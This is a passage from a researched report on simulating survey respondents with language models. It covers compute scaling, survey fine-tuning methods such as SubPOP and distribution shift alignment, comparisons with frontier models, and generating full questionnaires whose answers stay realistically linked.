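where L is the model's loss on the task, C is the compute, α sets the starting level and β is the rate of improvement. If β is −0.25, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.25), or 0.56.

Compute explained 85% of the variation in loss on the World Values Survey, 97% on Psych-101 and 88% on the panel study, even though nobody was training the models for these tasks.

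Loss doesn't measure how often a model is right, and these models were too weak to show how loss relates to accuracy. Ziems and colleagues therefore used 35 open base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters to fit a straight line or an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy. Combining the two steps gives an estimate of the compute needed to reach a given accuracy.

The second step is unnecessary for the World Values Survey, because the loss used there is the KL divergence between the real and predicted shares, which is already interpretable. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.35 for a model that predicts 90/9/1 when people split 60/30/10.

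| Task | Best result among the 35 models | Estimated extra compute for a better one |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Divergence of 0.23 for India, 0.48 for Myanmar | 83 times, for Myanmar to approach 0 |
| Psych-101 (one experiment that scales well) | 72% correct | 40 times, for 90% |
| Americans' Changing Lives | 65% correct | Over 1,000 times, for 70% |

The estimates in the last column are very rough, as Ziems and colleagues caution. The figure for Myanmar comes from dividing 0.48 by a slope of 0.25, which gives 1.92 powers of ten, or about 83 times the compute. This assumes that every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a fixed amount. Under the formula above, a slope of −0.25 means that every tenfold increase lowers it by a fixed percentage, so 83 times the compute would reduce the divergence from 0.48 to about 0.16, and no amount would bring it to zero.

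Even a perfect model would score above zero on this test, because the real shares are estimated from small samples. With n respondents and K options, chance alone produces an average divergence of about (K − 1)/(2n), which is 0.05 for 30 respondents and four options.

Yi 1.5 34B, which has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, did best on the panel study. Splitting a thousandfold increase in compute evenly between model size and training text would produce a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters and require 114 trillion tokens. The fitted line also implies that accuracy would reach only 77% at zero loss, but the line can't hold that far, because zero loss would mean certainty about every correct answer.

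Ziems and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted a model's loss to within 0.2% when extrapolating by a factor of 300. But Yi 1.5 34B already used roughly 7,000 times the compute of their own largest controlled model, and models trained with more compute would widen that gap.

### Where general ability and fidelity come apart

Compute isn't an exact measure of general ability, because developers can also raise benchmark scores by changing a model's training data. Ziems and colleagues combined each of the 35 models' results on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming into a single score, then checked how well that score predicted the model's loss for each country.

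General ability explained 60% of the variation in loss for Canada, but 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. Loss for Canada was most closely related to two tests of everyday common sense, Winograd and HellaSwag (correlations of −0.78 and −0.73), and only weakly to a programming test (−0.38). Training that mainly improves a model's programming therefore probably won't improve its survey answers much.

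The differences between countries correspond to how often each appears in the training text. In a sample of one billion tokens, Ziems and colleagues counted 27,107 mentions of large Canadian cities, 3,627 of Pakistani ones and 761 of cities in Myanmar. The more often a country's cities appeared, the more closely the models' fidelity for that country tracked their general ability (rank correlation 0.8).

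Scale may still help with Myanmar. Among the 85 controlled models, loss for Myanmar fell steadily as compute increased (r² = 0.9). Both results can hold if the 35 open models differ in their training data. Some of their developers added large amounts of synthetic text, which might raise benchmark scores without adding any information about Myanmar. More of the same web text, by contrast, would include at least a few more pages about the country.

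Nor does a strong link with general ability mean that a country's results are accurate. The lowest divergence was for India, not Canada.

Ziems and colleagues also expect scale alone to bring little improvement on at least a third of the Psych-101 experiments. In one of these, the models' loss did not fall with compute at all. The rewards from different options in that experiment were related, so participants could learn about one option by trying another. In seven others, including a study of risk aversion, accuracy hardly improved as loss fell.

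To test whether the models only lacked training on this kind of task, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 16 million tokens of Psych-101. Larger fine-tuned models then beat smaller ones on both of the tested experiments where scaling had been strong, but on only one of the five where it had been weak. That experiment was about how people's patience for delayed rewards relates to the way they explore.

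This result is weak evidence for or against training a model specially for surveys. It compares larger and smaller fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show how much the fine-tuning helped. It also concerns laboratory choices, and the models might respond quite differently to training on survey answers from Pakistan.

### Newer models, and models that reason

Ziems and colleagues showed that pre-training on more text with more compute gives a model more of the knowledge it needs to simulate respondents. They used only tasks with a fixed list of answers. They also used only base models, partly to avoid the loss of variety that post-training causes, so they didn't test whether a commercial assistant uses this knowledge when it answers as a persona. They don't expect pre-training compute alone to predict the fidelity of reasoning models, or of models that can search for information and use other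 tools.

For post-trained models, the benefit of size may depend on how a researcher prompts them. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested two sizes of the open model OLMo 3 on Pew's economic questions. The table shows the total variation distance between the models' answers and the real ones. Guessing an equal share for each answer option would score 0.271.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
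|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model states percentages | 0.285 | 0.185 |
| Post-trained model answers as individuals | 0.372 | 0.427 |
| Base model answers as individuals | 0.248 | 0.274 |

The larger model was much better at stating percentages, but somewhat worse at answering as individual people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stated percentages more accurately than either, with a distance of 0.142. Outsiders can't run the last row of the table on the leading companies' models, because the companies don't release the base versions.

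The last row is hard to reconcile with the steady gains that Ziems and colleagues found for base models. Differences in how the answers were collected could explain some of the gap. Ziems and colleagues read the probabilities of the listed options, whereas Grief-Albert and colleagues had the models respond freely, as if in an interview, and used another model to sort the replies into options. The sorting model agreed only moderately well with an expert (kappa 0.66), which adds noise. Two sizes of one model are also weak evidence for a trend.

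Broader comparisons favour larger models. Bang and colleagues found that larger and higher-tier models were consistently worth more respondents, including on polls conducted after training ended. However, SimBench recorded diminishing returns among its larger models.

A newer model can do worse than an older one on a particular survey. When Verasight tested five OpenAI models for its first report, the small GPT-4o-mini did best, and the newer o3 and GPT-5 then did worse. Verasight's second report, however, describes the same GPT-5 result as a negligible improvement. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models, from very small ones to large cloud-based ones, with a major US election survey. Performance varied substantially between models, estimates for subgroups were weak, and the results were highly sensitive to prompt wording.

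Letting a model reason before it answers has produced little consistent gain. Ahnert and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Qwen 3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and found that reasoning didn't reliably bring group results closer to the human ones and sometimes made them worse. *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a study of simulated participants in website tests, used a stronger model, GPT-5.2, to predict where people would click first. Agreement with the human ranking of click targets was 0.27 with reasoning switched off and 0.30 with reasoning at a medium setting, which was not a significant difference.

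The clearest exception is THESEUS, where Verasight told the model which characteristics to consider. Reasoning is most useful when a problem has a correct answer that a model can reach in steps, and a persona's opinion has no such answer. A model that reasons from a profile to a single choice may become more confident in the stereotype.

### Should a survey organisation wait?

Ziems and colleagues advise researchers who study well-represented populations to start investing in simulation now, for uses like pilot studies. They expect simulating people in places like Canada and China to become cheaper, faster and more reliable than surveying them. If they are right, a special model of Canadian opinion would not be worth building. But the prediction about reliability goes beyond their data. They scored the models against survey answers, which can show how closely a model matches a survey but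 not whether it is more reliable.

Models can also represent many people poorly within a country they cover well. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. When given persona prompts, the models predicted demographic groups' answers less accurately than if every group had been assigned the survey's overall average. They were less accurate for people with less education, low incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, their answers did not show real differences between groups in reported access to services, the kind of difference a government might commission a survey to find.

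A comparison of three current models can't show whether these gaps are shrinking. Asking the models for each group's percentages instead of using personas might also have given better results. Still, the pattern fits the AAPOR task force's suspicion that models are least accurate for the people who cost the most to reach.

Models are also less accurate outside rich countries. On surveys such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, even the best model Bang and colleagues tested was only as informative as 13 to 17 real respondents. Ziems and colleagues warn that careless use of simulation could widen this gap. They note that social scientists already generalise too readily from narrow samples, and simulation would give them a new reason to study the populations that models simulate best.

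Waiting for larger general-purpose models is reasonable for an organisation that wants national percentages on familiar subjects in a well-documented country. These models are improving at that task, and a specially trained model would have to beat each new release. Waiting is a much worse plan for anyone studying poor Canadians or rural Pakistanis, because it relies on developers to find text that may not exist. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but still holds that polling means asking real people.

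A special model doesn't have to compete with general-purpose ones, because its builders can fine-tune a newer open model when one appears. They only have to repeat the training run. The survey answers they already collected remain useful, even if only to show that the new model meets the requirements without being trained on them.

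## What does training on survey data improve?

Survey fine-tuning continues the training of an existing open model on real survey results. It largely corrects the overconfidence of chat models, and it makes even small models accurate on questions for which the training data includes other people's answers. The gains shrink as questions become less similar to those in the training data, and on new questions the leading general-purpose models of 2026 may already do better than fine-tuned ones.

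### From a survey table to a training example

A published survey table contains nearly everything the training needs. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, use rows like this one from the World Values Survey: in Andorra, 15% of people are very interested in politics, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. Training repeats four steps over thousands of such rows:

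1. Write a prompt that names the group and asks the question, with the options labelled A to D.
2. Read the model's option probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.
3. Measure how far the probabilities are from the real shares.
4. Adjust the model's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the difference.

The measure in step 3 is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real shares p and the model's probabilities q:

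loss = Σ p ln(p / q)

Suppose that people split 50/30/20 over three options and the model gives 80/15/5. The loss is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) = −0.235 + 0.208 + 0.277 = 0.25

A model that predicts 55/28/17 has a loss of only about 0.006. Predicting equal shares would give a loss of 0.07, so the overconfident model does worse than a uniform guess. The largest term in the overconfident model's loss comes from the third option, which a fifth of people choose but the model gives only 5%. If the model gave that option 0.1%, the term would rise from 0.28 to 1.06. Training on this loss is therefore a good way to get a model to give some probability to every answer that people choose.

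Step 4 adjusts each option's raw score (the number from which the model computes the option's probability) in proportion to the gap between p and q. In the example, training lowers the first option's score by 0.30 units and raises the other two by 0.15 each.

Most teams keep the model's original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices to it. One is 4,096 × 8 and the other is 8 × 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Cao and colleagues could therefore train their models on a single graphics processor.

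Training helps much more when the target is the full set of shares rather than only the most common answer. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) tested this with SubPOP, a dataset built from 3,229 questions in Pew's American Trends Panel and the answers of 22 American groups, such as Southerners, Protestants and people with low incomes. Before training, the Wasserstein distance between Llama 2 7B's answers and the real answers to a separate set of Pew questions was 0.173. Training on each group's most common answer reduced the distance only to 0.163, since in the example above it would teach the model to answer 100/0/0. Training on the full shares reduced it to 0.106.

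### New people, familiar questions

The easiest test uses the same questions as training but new respondents. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built the SurveyLM models from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models first on 44,000 interview dialogues and 411,000 survey records from the United States, Europe and China, and then on the surveys used in the test. The models received a person's profile and had to pick that person's answer.

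On a questionnaire that Lin and colleagues had given to 1,679 people, the version of SurveyLM built on Qwen 2.5 7B reduced the Wasserstein distance from 1.85 to 0.05. GPT-4o, with three examples in its prompt, had a distance of 1.79. SurveyLM also picked the right answer for 55% of individuals, compared with 48% for GPT-4o.

The test behind the thirtyfold reduction almost certainly reused questions for which the training data already included other people's answers, because the questionnaire produced only about ten answers per person. A method fitted to a thousand people's answers to a question will do well at predicting the next few hundred. Another of Lin and colleagues' results supports this explanation. When they kept the general training on 411,000 records but skipped the training on the test surveys, the distance was 2.0 to 2.2, about the same as for the untrained models. Individual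 accuracy rose to between 34% and 36%, but two of the untrained models had been right only about 15% of the time, which suggests that they often failed to give a valid answer.

The obvious alternative to such a model is a plain tally of the training answers, which Huang, Li and Shao (2025) include as a comparison in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They took 20 questions from each of five large surveys, drew samples of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents, and used each sample to estimate how narrow groups had answered in the full survey. Members of each group shared five or six background answers, such as age, sex and political interest.

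The sample's own shares differed from the full survey's by 0.135 on average. Models given ordinary survey fine-tuning on the same sample were off by 0.119 to 0.139, so some did worse than the sample itself. Their predictions were closer to the full survey than the sample's shares were for only 48% to 63% of groups. A researcher who already has a decent sample for a question therefore gains little from training a model on it in the usual way.

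Huang and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which trains the model on how answers change between groups. They call the method distribution shift alignment. Suppose the sample includes 400 older rural women but only 12 older urban women, so the shares of urban women giving each answer are mostly noise. Many other pairs of groups in the sample differ only in whether they live in the country or the city. If the city dwellers in those pairs typically score half a point higher on a 0–10 scale, the method raises the predicted answers of the older rural women by half a point and trains the model to predict these shifted answers for the older urban women. It estimates the shift separately at different points of the distribution (the lowest tenth of answers, the next tenth and so on) and corrects only the smaller group in each pair.

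This lowered the average distance to between 0.103 and 0.113, and it beat the tally for 94% to 99% of groups. Huang and colleagues estimate that it reduces the real data needed by 53% to 69%, but a rough check suggests a reduction of 38% for the smallest model. That model reduced the distance from 0.135 to 0.106. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, this is like having 1.6 times as many respondents. The advantage also faded in large samples.

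The second stage assumes that the difference between town and country is the same whatever people's age or religion. Survey statisticians have long used regression models in much the same way, without a language model, using data from some groups to improve estimates for others. The test didn't include a regression of this kind among the competing methods, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the language model and how much from ordinary smoothing.

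### New countries and groups

Cao and colleagues trained seven open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 150 questions and 46 countries. They held out all eight African countries in their data and 61 questions about politics to test new countries and new questions separately. The table shows the Wasserstein distance before and after training for the two versions of Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Base model | Chat model |
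|---|---|---|
| African countries, questions used in training | 0.116 → 0.073 | 0.139 → 0.060 |
| Countries used in training, political questions | 0.097 → 0.081 | 0.130 → 0.073 |
| African countries, political questions | 0.097 → 0.087 | 0.126 → 0.080 |

Training helped much more with new countries than with new questions. For the base model, it reduced the distance by 37% when only the countries were new, 16% when only the questions were new, and 10% when both were.

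Most of what training added was knowledge of how people anywhere tend to answer a given question, so the good results for Africa don't mean that the model learned much about Africa. Cao and colleagues repeated the test with a randomly chosen wrong country in the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, training raised the base model's score from 0.768 to 0.858 with the right country and to 0.823 with the wrong one. About 60% of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the country named. For the chat model, the share was about three quarters.

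If so, a simple average of the training countries' answers should be hard to beat. Cao and colleagues report that this average had a similarity of only 0.51, far worse than even the untrained base model. That is difficult to reconcile with the tests by Bang and colleagues, where another population's real answer to the same question was worth 10 respondents, more than any of their five open models. The two studies used different surveys and measures, but a survey organisation should run this comparison itself before training a model.

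Within one country, survey training carries over well to groups not named in the training data. Suh and colleagues measured how much training reduced the distance between the model's answers and those of real respondents, excluding the unavoidable part, which is the distance between the respondents and a random resample of them. For people aged 65 and over, one of the unnamed groups, the distance fell from 0.195 to 0.115. The unavoidable part was 0.013, so training removed 0.080 of the avoidable 0.182, or 44%. The average reduction was 43% for unnamed groups and 47% for the 22 named ones.

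The training data had no labels for these groups, but it included answers from their members under other labels. A retired Protestant woman on Pew's panel, for example, contributed to the data for women and for Protestants, even though no row was labelled "65+". Still, the model learned to use the labels. Suh and colleagues trained it on only two levels of education, then compared its predictions for six. Predictions were similar for people with similar education and differed more as the levels grew further apart, as answers do among real Americans. The untrained model showed no such pattern.

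### New questions

New questions are the test that matters most to a survey organisation.

Suh and colleagues got much better results here than Cao and colleagues. They tested their models on 500 contentious Pew questions, covering topics such as guns and trust in science, from survey waves they left out of the training data. Predicting an equal share of respondents for each answer option would score 0.178 on these questions.

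| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

Training reduced the distance by 32% to 40%. It also removed almost all of the benefit of using a larger model. The smallest model, once trained, easily beat the untrained model ten times its size, and when both were trained, they differed by only 0.012.

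The most likely reason the two studies' results differ is that Suh and colleagues trained on 3,229 questions, while Cao and colleagues trained on only 150. Training on answers from 46 countries to the same 150 questions can teach a model a lot about how countries differ, but little about how answers vary from question to question. Suh and colleagues' training and test questions are also closer in topic, because both sets come from the same American panel.

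More data would improve the models, but slowly. Training on a quarter of SubPOP produced 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full dataset. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would reach a distance of 0.07 with 25 times as much data, which works out to a reduction of about 7% per doubling. With the same groups, that much data would require about 80,000 questions. Pew runs about 20 surveys a year, and each one in SubPOP supplied about 60 usable questions, so Pew's panel alone would need more than 60 years to produce them. Pooling many pollsters' archives would be faster, though their wording and methods differ.

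Distribution shift alignment also seems to help with new questions, but its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is uncertain. Huang and colleagues reused Cao and colleagues' data and report a distance of 0.064 for Llama 3 8B on the political questions, compared with 0.081 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the 0.081 is for the base version of the model. With ordinary fine-tuning, the chat version had scored 0.073 on those questions and 0.060 on African countries, where distribution shift alignment scored 0.064. The comparison for the two Qwen 3 models is even weaker, because the figures Huang and colleagues give for ordinary fine-tuning are identical to those Cao and colleagues had reported for two different models.

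All of these tests used surveys that were already public, so the underlying models' training data may have included reports of some of the results. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) avoids this problem with a preregistered test, in which the predictions were made before the results were known. It compares a model without survey training to two versions trained on survey data from 2024 and 2025. The test uses 22 questions on topics such as public transport and vacant lots.

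The trained versions were no better at predicting which questions would get high or low average answers. The rank correlation with the real averages was 0.71 for the untrained model and 0.69 and 0.64 for the trained ones. But the spread of the trained versions' answers was much more realistic, with an average variance of 0.09, compared with 0.06 for the untrained model and 0.10 for the real answers. They were also better at predicting which questions would divide people (0.44 and 0.43, compared with 0.31). Still, for both trained versions, the simulated distribution differed significantly from the real one on at least 21 of the 22 questions.

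### New surveys

A model trained on one organisation's surveys might learn only that organisation's habits, such as its usual answer scales. Suh and colleagues tested this on 133 questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, which another institution runs. Training on Pew's questions removed 39% to 42% of the distance, slightly more than on Pew questions left out of training. Cao and colleagues found smaller but clear gains when they trained on the World Values Survey and tested on Pew's international surveys. In ten countries covered in training, the chat version of Llama 3 identified the most common answer 56% of the time, up from 47%.

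A different institution is therefore not much of an obstacle by itself, but the General Social Survey covers the same country as Pew's panel and many of the same subjects. The limits appear when the population and the questions both change. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) applied a SubPOP-trained model to the World Values Survey, and the model's similarity to the real answers was 0.74. A method that combined simulated respondents, with weights fitted to each group's real answers to other questions in the same survey, reached 0.84. Access to those answers was a large advantage, so the comparison is weak evidence about which technique is better. It does show that training on 3,229 American questions did not make up for the lack of local data.

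An independent replication also found that the benefit depends on overlap between the training data and the test. *Population Fidelity* (2026) applies both training recipes, with their original data, to a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. The version trained on Cao and colleagues' data matched the centre of the real answers best, with a score of 0.883. The untrained model, the SubPOP version and two others scored between 0.827 and 0.843. But Cao and colleagues' data included the questions on happiness and social trust for four of the five countries in the test, while SubPOP contained nothing about Germany or Mexico.

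The choice between starting from a base or a chat model also matters more on a new survey. Suh and colleagues trained both versions of Llama 2 7B, and the two scored almost the same on new Pew questions (0.106 for base and 0.109 for chat). On the General Social Survey, the chat version was clearly worse (0.148 compared with 0.121). With Llama 3, Cao and colleagues found the chat version slightly better on average, so there is no general rule about which to choose.

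### Does training restore variety?

Training on survey data improves the variety of answers within a group, provided that the researcher reads the answers correctly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the chance that two random answers match. If people's answers split 50/30/20 across three options, that chance is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If a model's answers split 80/15/5, the chance is 0.67, which is 1.75 times as high. The ideal ratio is 1.

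Three of the four small chat models in the experiment began with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the ideal on American and international surveys. Very small training sets could make the ratio worse. One model that started close to the right variety reached a ratio of 2.2 on the General Social Survey before it recovered.

Ziaei's finding that survey training usually narrows the answers is compatible with this, because the finding is based on each simulated person's most probable answer. If a well-trained model gave three options probabilities of 55%, 28% and 17%, this method would return the first option every time. The answers would vary only if the researcher sampled them according to those probabilities.

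Differences between countries are harder to restore. In Cao and colleagues' tests, every model's predictions varied less across countries than the real answers did, with or without training. Training slightly increased this variation for the base version of Llama 3 and reduced it for the chat version. The loss function helps explain the low variation. Suppose 80% of people agree with a statement in one country and 40% in another, and the model can't predict from the countries' names which has the higher rate. It minimises its average loss by predicting 60% for both. Each country then has a plausible amount of disagreement, but the 40-point gap between them is gone.

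### Uneven gains and inherited errors

Some groups can gain much less from training than the average. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) breaks down a trained model's accuracy by age and religion. Accuracy rose from 44% to 65% for Buddhists aged 25 to 34, but only from 42% to 56% for Muslims aged 55 to 64, so the gap between them grew from 2 points to 9. These groups had only 77 and 51 members, so the exact figures are uncertain.

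Suh and colleagues found more even gains, from 38% to 54% of the avoidable distance for the 22 groups in their training data. They think this is because every group had the same number of training examples. Those examples can still differ in quality. Hindus made up 0.9% of respondents in one Pew wave, so a wave of 5,000 people would include only about 45. With four answer options, chance alone would produce a divergence of about 3 / (2 × 45) = 0.033 from the true shares among all Hindus, six times the loss of the 55/28/17 model above. A model trained to match such figures exactly would learn this sampling noise.

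Training on survey data also reproduces the survey's systematic errors. A panel with a 3% response rate may overrepresent people who follow politics, even after weighting. A model that fits the panel's results perfectly would then overstate how closely the public follows politics, and testing it on later waves of the same panel would not reveal the error. How researchers handle missing answers also affects what the model learns. Cao and colleagues removed refusals from their data, so their models could not learn how often people refuse. Suh and colleagues kept "refused" as an option in the example they give.

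Training on survey data makes a model's predictions much less sensitive to how the prompt is worded. Huang and colleagues reworded their prompts in four ways without changing the meaning. On average, the divergence between the predictions for different versions was about 13 times smaller after ordinary survey fine-tuning than before. The order of the answer options still mattered somewhat. When Cao and colleagues shuffled it, the trained chat model's similarity on African countries fell from 0.88 to 0.82, still well above the untrained model's 0.65.

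### Do small trained models still beat the best general-purpose models?

Models trained on survey data beat the general-purpose models of their time, but those comparisons are now of little use. Lin and colleagues compared SurveyLM with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. Suh and colleagues and Cao and colleagues mostly compared small models trained on survey data with the same models before that training.

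The prompting also put the untrained models at a disadvantage. Cao and colleagues read the probabilities that the chat version of Llama 3 gave each answer option, a method that works poorly for chat models, and got an average similarity of 0.61. When they asked the same model to write out the percentages, it reached 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the trained model. Asking for percentages would therefore have delivered about 60% of the improvement without any training.

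Neither these three teams nor Huang and colleagues compared their trained models with a frontier model from 2026. Bang and colleagues tested 2026 frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, but no survey-trained models. They note that survey training might overcome the limits they found. These studies therefore don't show directly how SubPOP, SurveyLM or the others compare with 2026 frontier models.

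The closest thing to a direct test comes from *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), which compares a specialised model that runs on the user's own hardware with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. All three received the same input and estimated how particular groups had answered recent opinion surveys. The specialised model tied with the Claude models, with a total variation distance (lower is better) of 0.0608 against their 0.0607 to 0.0624. A conventional statistical model based on demographics did worse, at 0.0676.

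The specialised model was slightly better at judging whether a group was above or below the national figure. It got the direction right for 84% of the real differences, compared with 79% to 83% for the Claude models. But the Claude models predicted exactly the national figure for 14% to 20% of the groups, which counted as half right. When they predicted a difference, all the models got the direction right 87% to 88% of the time.

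On new questions, the general-purpose models were more accurate. The specialised model's error was 0.047, at least a quarter larger than their errors of 0.033 and 0.037. This is one test of one specialised model, but in the older studies, too, training helped least with unfamiliar questions. A frontier model learns far more about the world in training than a small one does, and a few thousand survey questions can't make up for that difference.

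Training a much larger open model might change the comparison, but Suh and colleagues' results offer only modest support for this. Moving from 7 to 70 billion parameters improved the trained models by 0.012 on new Pew questions and by 0.025 on the General Social Survey.

Frontier models can also use survey data without any training. Suh and colleagues found that adding five example questions with their real results to the prompt did little to help the small models of 2023 and 2024. But Bang and colleagues found that giving Claude Fable 5.2 ten real results from the same survey raised its worth from 31 respondents to 45. Both these results and the answers used for training have to come from real interviews. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) therefore treats a survey-trained model, Qwen3 14B, as a supplement to new interviews.

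## Can a model reproduce one person's whole set of answers?

A model trained on one survey question at a time can give accurate percentages for each question and still combine answers in ways that few real people do, because its training doesn't connect a person's answers across questions. Newer methods are much better at producing realistic combinations. Predicting a particular person's answers remains difficult, even for a model given hundreds of that person's earlier answers.

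### Why correct percentages are not enough

Suppose that in two populations, 70% of people trust vaccines and 60% trust banks. The populations could still look like this:

| Answers | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts vaccines and banks | 42% | 55% |
| Trusts vaccines only | 28% | 15% |
| Trusts banks only | 18% | 5% |
| Trusts neither | 12% | 25% |

The two kinds of trust are unrelated in population A (a correlation of 0) and closely related in population B (0.58). This difference changes the results of cross-tabulations and regressions. Among people who distrust vaccines, 40% also distrust banks in A, compared with 83% in B. In a regression, people who trust vaccines would be no more likely than others to trust banks in A, but 62 points more likely in B.

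Scales depend on it too. Researchers often add up several answers to measure one thing, such as trust in institutions, and use Cronbach's alpha to check that the questions belong together:

α = r / (r − 1) × (1 − Σ Var(Yⱼ) / Var(Σ Yⱼ))

Here r is the number of questions and Yⱼ is the answer to question j. If the answers are unrelated, as in population A, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances, so alpha is 0. In population B, the variances of the two answers are 0.21 and 0.24 and the variance of their sum is 0.71, so alpha is 0.73. A researcher would abandon the scale in A and probably keep it in B, even though the percentages for each question are the same in both populations.

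Simulations that draw each answer separately lose any link between answers that the persona's profile doesn't explain.

### Two models and a projection

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, describe a method called FullRespondent-LLM that trains one model on percentages and another on combinations. The same three researchers developed distribution shift alignment. Their new method has three stages:

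1. They fine-tune a model on single questions. It reads a person's background and one question, and gives a probability for each answer. Averaging these probabilities over the people in a group, such as young women in one country, gives the target shares for that group.
2. They fine-tune a second model on complete questionnaires from real respondents. This model sees a person's previous answers before it predicts the next one, and the order of the questions changes at random during training. It then writes 16 complete questionnaires for each simulated person.
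3. They give each of these questionnaires a weight, so that the weighted shares for every question match the targets from the first model. Finally, they draw whole questionnaires at random according to the weights.

The third stage never edits an answer. It only changes how often each complete questionnaire appears, which is why the links between answers survive. Suppose the first model estimates that 70% of a group trusts vaccines and 60% trusts banks, but only 60% of the second model's questionnaires express trust in vaccines:

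| Answers | Second model's questionnaires | After the projection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts vaccines and banks | 50% | 54.4% | 1.09 |
| Trusts vaccines only | 10% | 15.6% | 1.56 |
| Trusts banks only | 10% | 5.6% | 0.56 |
| Trusts neither | 30% | 24.4% | 0.81 |

The software finds the weights by correcting one question at a time. It multiplies the questionnaires that express trust in vaccines by 70/60 and the others by 30/40. That fixes the vaccine total but raises trust in banks to 65.8%. The software then corrects the bank total, which shifts the vaccine total slightly. After a few rounds, both totals are right. Pollsters have long weighted real samples the same way.

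Many tables have totals of 70% and 60%, including populations A and B above. The projection chooses the one closest to the second model's table P, which is the table Q that minimises

D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q ln(Q / P)

Huang and colleagues call this reverse KL. Ordinary survey fine-tuning minimises the divergence in the other direction, with the human shares as the first argument. The divergence from P is 0.03 for the projected table and 0.21 for Population A, because Population A has the right totals but not the link between the answers.

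This choice of divergence keeps the odds ratio unchanged. In the second model's questionnaires, the odds of trusting banks are 5 to 1 among people who trust vaccines and 1 to 3 among people who don't, so the odds ratio is 15. The projection leaves it at 15 but changes the correlation slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55, because the correlation also depends on the totals. Minimising the divergence in the other direction would generally change the odds ratio too.

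The guarantee has a practical limit because the software can only reweight questionnaires that the second model has written. If no questionnaire in a group includes an answer expressing distrust of banks, reweighting can't add one. The largest gap between a target share and the share the software could reach was 20 percentage points with one questionnaire per simulated person and 0.1 points with 16.

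### How well it works on two public surveys

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the 21 questions about personal values in the European Social Survey and on 12 questions from TALIS, an international survey in which teachers rate their own abilities. They compared it with the untrained model, with ordinary fine-tuning on single questions, and with a model that answers in a fixed order and sees its earlier answers. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on the hardest test, in which both the countries and the questions were absent from training.

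The first column for each survey shows the average gap between simulated and human alphas. The second uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure errors in combinations of answers. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Values: alpha | Values: combinations | Teachers: alpha | Teachers: combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
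| Untrained model | 0.470 | 0.141 | 0.796 | 0.311 |
| Trained on single questions | 0.378 | 0.061 | 0.776 | 0.159 |
| Answers in a fixed order | 0.099 | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.040 |
| FullRespondent-LLM | 0.078 | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.029 |

An error of 0.776 in alpha is very large. The model trained on single questions gave fairly accurate percentages, but each simulated teacher's answers to different questions were almost unrelated. FullRespondent-LLM had the smallest errors on both measures in all 12 comparisons (two surveys, two underlying models and three kinds of test), and its single-question percentages were about as accurate as the single-question model's.

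Most of the improvement in alpha comes from training on whole questionnaires, not from the projection. In one test on the values questions, the second model's error in alpha was 0.076 on its own and 0.078 after the projection. The projection reduced the error in combinations from 0.028 to 0.022. So a survey organisation that wants a simpler method could get much of the benefit by training one model on complete records with the questions in random order.

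Huang and colleagues also tested whether the simulated records are useful for analysis. They fitted a conventional statistical model that predicts each answer from a person's other answers and demographics. Its log-loss on new people was 1.411 when fitted to real questionnaires and 1.421, nearly as good, when fitted to simulated ones. In a market-research test, the simulated answers led to the most profitable price and stock level for small treats, but with only 97 people in the test, the lead over the fixed-order model was not statistically significant.

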